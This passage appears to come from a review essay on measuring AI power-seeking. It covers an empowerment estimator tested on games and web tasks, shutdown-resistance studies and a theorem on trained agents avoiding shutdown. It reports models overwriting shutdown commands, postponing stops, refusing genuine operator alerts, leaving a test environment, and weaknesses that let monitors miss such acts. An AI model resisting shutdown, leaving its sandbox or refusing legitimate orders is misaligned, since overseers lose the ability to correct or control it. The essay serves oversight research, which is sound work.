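The first experiments used two games small enough to check the estimates by counting. GPT-4o-mini moved around a five-by-five grid containing boxes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves disks between three rods and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. EELMA ranked the states much as direct counting did, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. States in which boxes shut the agent in scored low if it couldn't move them and high if it could, as in Klyubin and colleagues' 2005 experiment with a pushable box.

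The researchers then varied the agents while keeping the games the same. When they removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, estimated empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in the gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi. Letting the agent remember its last three steps raised the Tower of Hanoi estimate from about 0.3 bits to 0.4. Larger Qwen2.5 models scored higher than smaller ones, but size had no consistent effect for Gemma 3 or Llama 3.2. In all these comparisons, estimated empowerment rose and fell with the average reward.

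None of these changes added or removed any of the agent's moves, so the open-loop capacity of each position stayed the same. Song and colleagues also computed a capacity with the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm, and found that the agents used a smaller share of it in games with more boxes or disks. That share may be a better measure of skill than the raw estimate, because it accounts for how much influence the game offers. But computing it requires a model of the environment, which evaluators rarely have for a real website.

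### Browsing the web

The more realistic tests used WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites. Four models, all well behind current ones, did tasks on GitLab, Reddit, a shop and the shop's administration pages. The measure of performance was discounted reward, which gives a success less weight the longer it takes.

On three of the sites, estimated empowerment rose with discounted reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, although each correlation was calculated from only four models. There was no relationship in the shop, perhaps because the tasks there depended more on reasoning about prices than on reaching the right page. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39. Simpler scores, such as how varied the agent's actions or visited pages were, had correlations of at most 0.16.

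The figures for Reddit show how loose the connection can be:

| Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Estimated empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5% | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
| o3 | 17% | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |

The o3 model completed more than three times as many tasks as GPT-4o-mini, with about the same estimated empowerment. The fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, did badly at the tasks but had a similar estimate. In 41% of its runs, it left the test copy of Reddit for outside sites, mostly the real Reddit, where it saw many pages unrelated to its task. Song and colleagues treat this as inflating the estimate. Someone worried about power would want to notice an agent leaving its test environment, but can't use the estimate alone to tell that agent from one that is good at its tasks.

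The estimator failed differently on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. On airline tasks, estimated empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 bits to 0.74. On retail tasks, where the models passed only 3% to 7% of the time, the smaller models scored higher. They invented invalid tool calls, each of which produced its own error message, and the estimator counted the variety of messages as influence, much as a robot can score highly by twitching.

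The correlation with success is fairly good evidence for the claim about competence, at least where the models can do the tasks. The same correlation counts against using EELMA to measure power-seeking. Removing step-by-step reasoning lowered the gridworld agent's estimate by about 95%. The change made the agent less capable, but there is no reason to think it made the agent less interested in power. If evaluators read the estimate as a measure of power-seeking, almost any improvement in a model's skill would look like a change of motive. Song and colleagues say that high empowerment does not necessarily mean that an agent is power-seeking, though they suggest EELMA as a first screen for such behaviour.

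### Logging in

For their example of such a screen, they changed the shop's administration site so that the agent was no longer logged in automatically and had to find a username and password on another page. GPT-4o with a one-step memory logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. GPT-4o-mini never did, and GPT-4o without memory failed in all 20 of its runs. Typing valid credentials scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. The difference came mainly from passwords. It was not statistically significant for usernames alone, which makes sense because a username doesn't give access without the right password.

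EELMA identified this moment even though nobody had specified that passwords matter, so it could help someone search thousands of logs. But the agent needed to log in to do its task, and the standard instructions gave the address of the page with the credentials. The agent gained only the access the task required, so it wasn't seeking power by Azarm and colleagues' definition.

The score for a single action measures how far it shifts the future away from what the agent's usual behaviour would lead to, so an action can score high even if the agent gains nothing from it. If an agent presses its own off switch in 1% of its visits to some state, and nothing else turns it off, then pressing the switch scores log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, leaving aside the random delay. The same method would flag an agent that gives up its administrator rights. To tell gains from losses, one would have to compare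 potential empowerment before and after the action.

Averaging can also hide a single high-scoring action. If one action in a twenty-step run scores 1 bit and the other nineteen score 0, the average is 0.05 bits. A monitor would therefore have to examine individual peaks.

### The direction of error

A true lower bound on influence can show that an agent has a lot of influence, but can't rule it out. A bound of 3 bits would establish that the agent has at least that much, while an agent with a bound of 0.1 bits could have any larger amount.

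EELMA's estimate can be too high or too low, so it isn't even a lower bound. In training, its two classifiers provide lower bounds on two quantities: the information the current observation gives about the future, and the information the observation and action give together. Effective empowerment is the second quantity minus the first. Suppose the true values are 4 and 5 bits, so effective empowerment is 1 bit. If training captures all 4 bits of the first quantity but only 4.5 of the second, the difference is 0.5 bits, which is too low. If it captures 3 bits of the first and 4.5 of the second, the difference is 1.5 bits, which is too high. In practice EELMA subtracts the classifiers' raw scores, which contain offsets that may not cancel, and this can also make the estimate too high or too low. This is how the estimate for an invalid password could be negative, although mutual information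 never is.

In the games, EELMA's estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. In one comparison, it gave an average of 0.149 bits for the gridworld, against a true value of 0.134, and 0.223 bits for the Tower of Hanoi, against a true value of 0.295. With paraphrased text, the Tower of Hanoi estimate fell to 0.025 bits, which is 0.270 below the true value. That gap is hard to reconcile with the typical error of 0.127 bits per state that the paper also reports for paraphrased Tower of Hanoi text.

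Even a perfect estimator would miss the effects of actions the agent never tried. If a model has an administrator's password but doesn't use it, the logs contain no record of what the password would have allowed, and collecting more logs doesn't help if the model still doesn't use it. Potential empowerment may therefore be high even when every estimate from ordinary use is low.

An agent's behavior in ordinary tasks gives only a lower limit on what it could do. When Azarm and colleagues explicitly prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power, it did so in every run, but it took more power than it needed in only about 5.6% of ordinary tasks. Telling an agent to pursue many goals in turn gets closer to what it could do, but this also gives only a lower limit.

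### Counting what agents do

Other researchers count behaviour directly instead of estimating influence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes the usual proxies for power-seeking as evading human control and refusing or sabotaging shutdown, and gives the example of models that overwrote a shutdown command while solving maths problems. In the fullest version of that experiment, by Schlatter and colleagues, the three most capable of thirteen models avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time.

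*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) notes that shutdown resistance depended heavily on the instructions. Asking the models to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, researchers also told three leading models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. In many of the original cases, the agents were probably finishing their assigned job because nobody had made clear that shutdown took priority.

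*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that avoids relying on one artificial task. It cuts off a recording of an agent at work, inserts a request to stop and observes how a model responds. The study ran 63,000 such tests on seven models and gave the agent a way to check that the request came from its operator. Agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests built from one programming benchmark, 3.6% of those from a benchmark of command-line tasks and 1.4% of those from developers' real conversations.

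In a smaller set of tests, they removed the means of checking. They also hid forged stop requests in files that the agent would read, where the right response was to carry on. These are the results for five of the models on the command-line tasks:

| Model | Didn't stop, request checkable | Didn't stop, not checkable | Stopped for a forged request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
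| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

Fable 5 stopped every time it could check the order, although it looks resistant in the second column. Some apparent resistance to shutdown is therefore caution about who is giving the order. Caution doesn't explain all of it, because in the tests based on developers' conversations, 61% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Often it put the task first or wanted to finish work that was nearly done. In nearly a fifth of the failures in these tests, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which is a milder failure.

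The choice of category matters as much in Azarm and colleagues' study. Their estimates of 0 to about 5% exclude refusals to abandon a task after a security alert with the correct code, which they counted separately as resistance to a change of goal. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60% to 70% of these alerts, usually saying that somebody was trying to trick it, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. Conversely, some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's excess came from confusion, because it saw a list of future tasks and started on them without being asked.

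Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues provide the best evidence about why agents take shortcuts. When the instructions permitted a shortcut, agents took it in about 8% of runs if it helped with the task and in about 0.5% if it didn't. A separate review of the 86 cases of shortcuts found that 83 were aimed at completing the task, and in 74 of those the agent had tried the official route first. The agents seem to have taken shortcuts to finish their tasks, and there is only slight evidence that they sought control more generally.

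None of these studies estimates empowerment, and Song and colleagues don't count power-seeking behaviour, so nobody seems to know whether empowerment and power-seeking behaviour are correlated. There is reason to doubt that they are. Suppose an agent resists shutdown with probability r, and its choice determines whether it is still running later. That choice contributes h(r) bits to its effective empowerment, which is 0 bits if it never resists, 0.22 bits if it resists 3.6% of the time, 1 bit if it resists half the time, and 0 bits again if it always resists. This choice would therefore add the same amount to an estimate from logs whether the agent always resists or never does.

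### A prediction about trained agents

Theorists tried to predict power-seeking in trained agents before there was much behaviour to count. Turner and colleagues' theorems concern reward functions in general, while training is supposed to select particular ones. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore asked what happens if an agent learns a goal that fits its training but is not necessarily the intended one. Their example is an agent trained on a game in which a coin always lies at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the training equally well. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent ignores it and runs to the end.

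Their theorem concerns such an agent in a new situation, from which it can't get back to any state it met in training. The agent can shut down or carry on. Shutting down gives it a reward only once, but if it carries on, it can return to some other states and collect their rewards repeatedly.

1. Take any learned goal for which shutting down is best.
2. Swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can revisit.
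3. If the agent cares enough about the future, carrying on is now best.
4. The swap changes nothing that the agent met in training, so the new goal fits its training just as well.

If the agent can revisit n states often enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown. With eight such states, the bound is eight ninths, the same figure as for the patient robot on nine cells.

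Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits, which lets them turn a share of goals into a probability. They list this as a simplifying assumption, along with the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) instead examines how fragile good behaviour is in an agent that doesn't resist shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that Krakovna and Kramar's 2023 result is analytic, not experimental, and describes it as an open question whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

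Thorstad objects to the assumption of equal likelihood, which implies that training has no influence on how an agent behaves in states it hasn't visited. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes would be as likely as not to steal an albino one. Real models generalise much better than this, so he concludes that the theorem adds little to the case for expecting resistance. This objection seems right about language models. The low rates in Biyani and colleagues' tests are consistent with it, but they don't refute the theorem, because models that have learned to follow instructions have probably met requests to stop before. The theorem also involves no request, only an agent choosing between two actions. The theorem is still a useful warning about situations that have nothing relevant in common with training.

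### A test that could validate a measure

To find out whether any of these measures tracks power-seeking, researchers would need agents whose motives they already know. They could start from one model and train several versions of it on the same office tasks:

- an ordinary version, rewarded only for finishing;
- a power-seeking version, which also gets a bonus for any access or resources it holds at the end;
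- a busy version, which gets a bonus for equally long detours that change nothing;
- a weaker version, which is the ordinary one from earlier in its training.

The first three agents would have to complete equally many tasks, in equally many steps, when there is no influence to gain. Otherwise a measure of competence could distinguish them and be mistaken for a measure of motive. The office should be a small simulation, so that researchers can compute potential empowerment exactly instead of estimating it from logs.

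Each task would then include a chance to gain influence, such as an administrator's key. The instructions should permit the agent to take it, so that the test measures power-seeking rather than rule-breaking. The goals should vary so that the key is necessary for some tasks, convenient for others and useless for the rest. In some runs, the key should open nothing, and the agent should know this.

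The delivery robot from earlier shows what to expect. Taking the master key raised its potential empowerment from 2 bits to 5. On errands where the key is useless, three kinds of agent would produce these results:

| Agent | Takes the useless key | Effective empowerment of that choice | Average gain in potential empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Never | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Power-seeking | Always | 0 bits | 3 bits |
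| Careless | Half the time, at random | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |

Effective empowerment is the same for the ordinary and power-seeking agents and highest for the careless one. The gain in potential empowerment, which the seeking score measures here, is highest for the power-seeking agent, but the careless agent's gain is still half as large. The dummy key distinguishes these two agents, because the careless agent will pick it up as often as the real key, while the power-seeking agent will leave it.

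A valid measure should rank the power-seeking version above both the ordinary and the busy one, and give the ordinary and weaker versions similar values. It should also work for kinds of influence that the bonus didn't reward. If the bonus was for collecting keys, the test should include computing budgets, control over other agents and chances to postpone shutdown. Otherwise, the measure might only detect a learned habit of collecting keys.

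Such a study would need many runs if the behaviour is as rare as in existing benchmarks. Researchers would need about 430 runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of distinguishing, at the usual significance level, one that takes unneeded influence 5% of the time from one that does so 10% of the time. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had 168 runs per model, spread over eight conditions.
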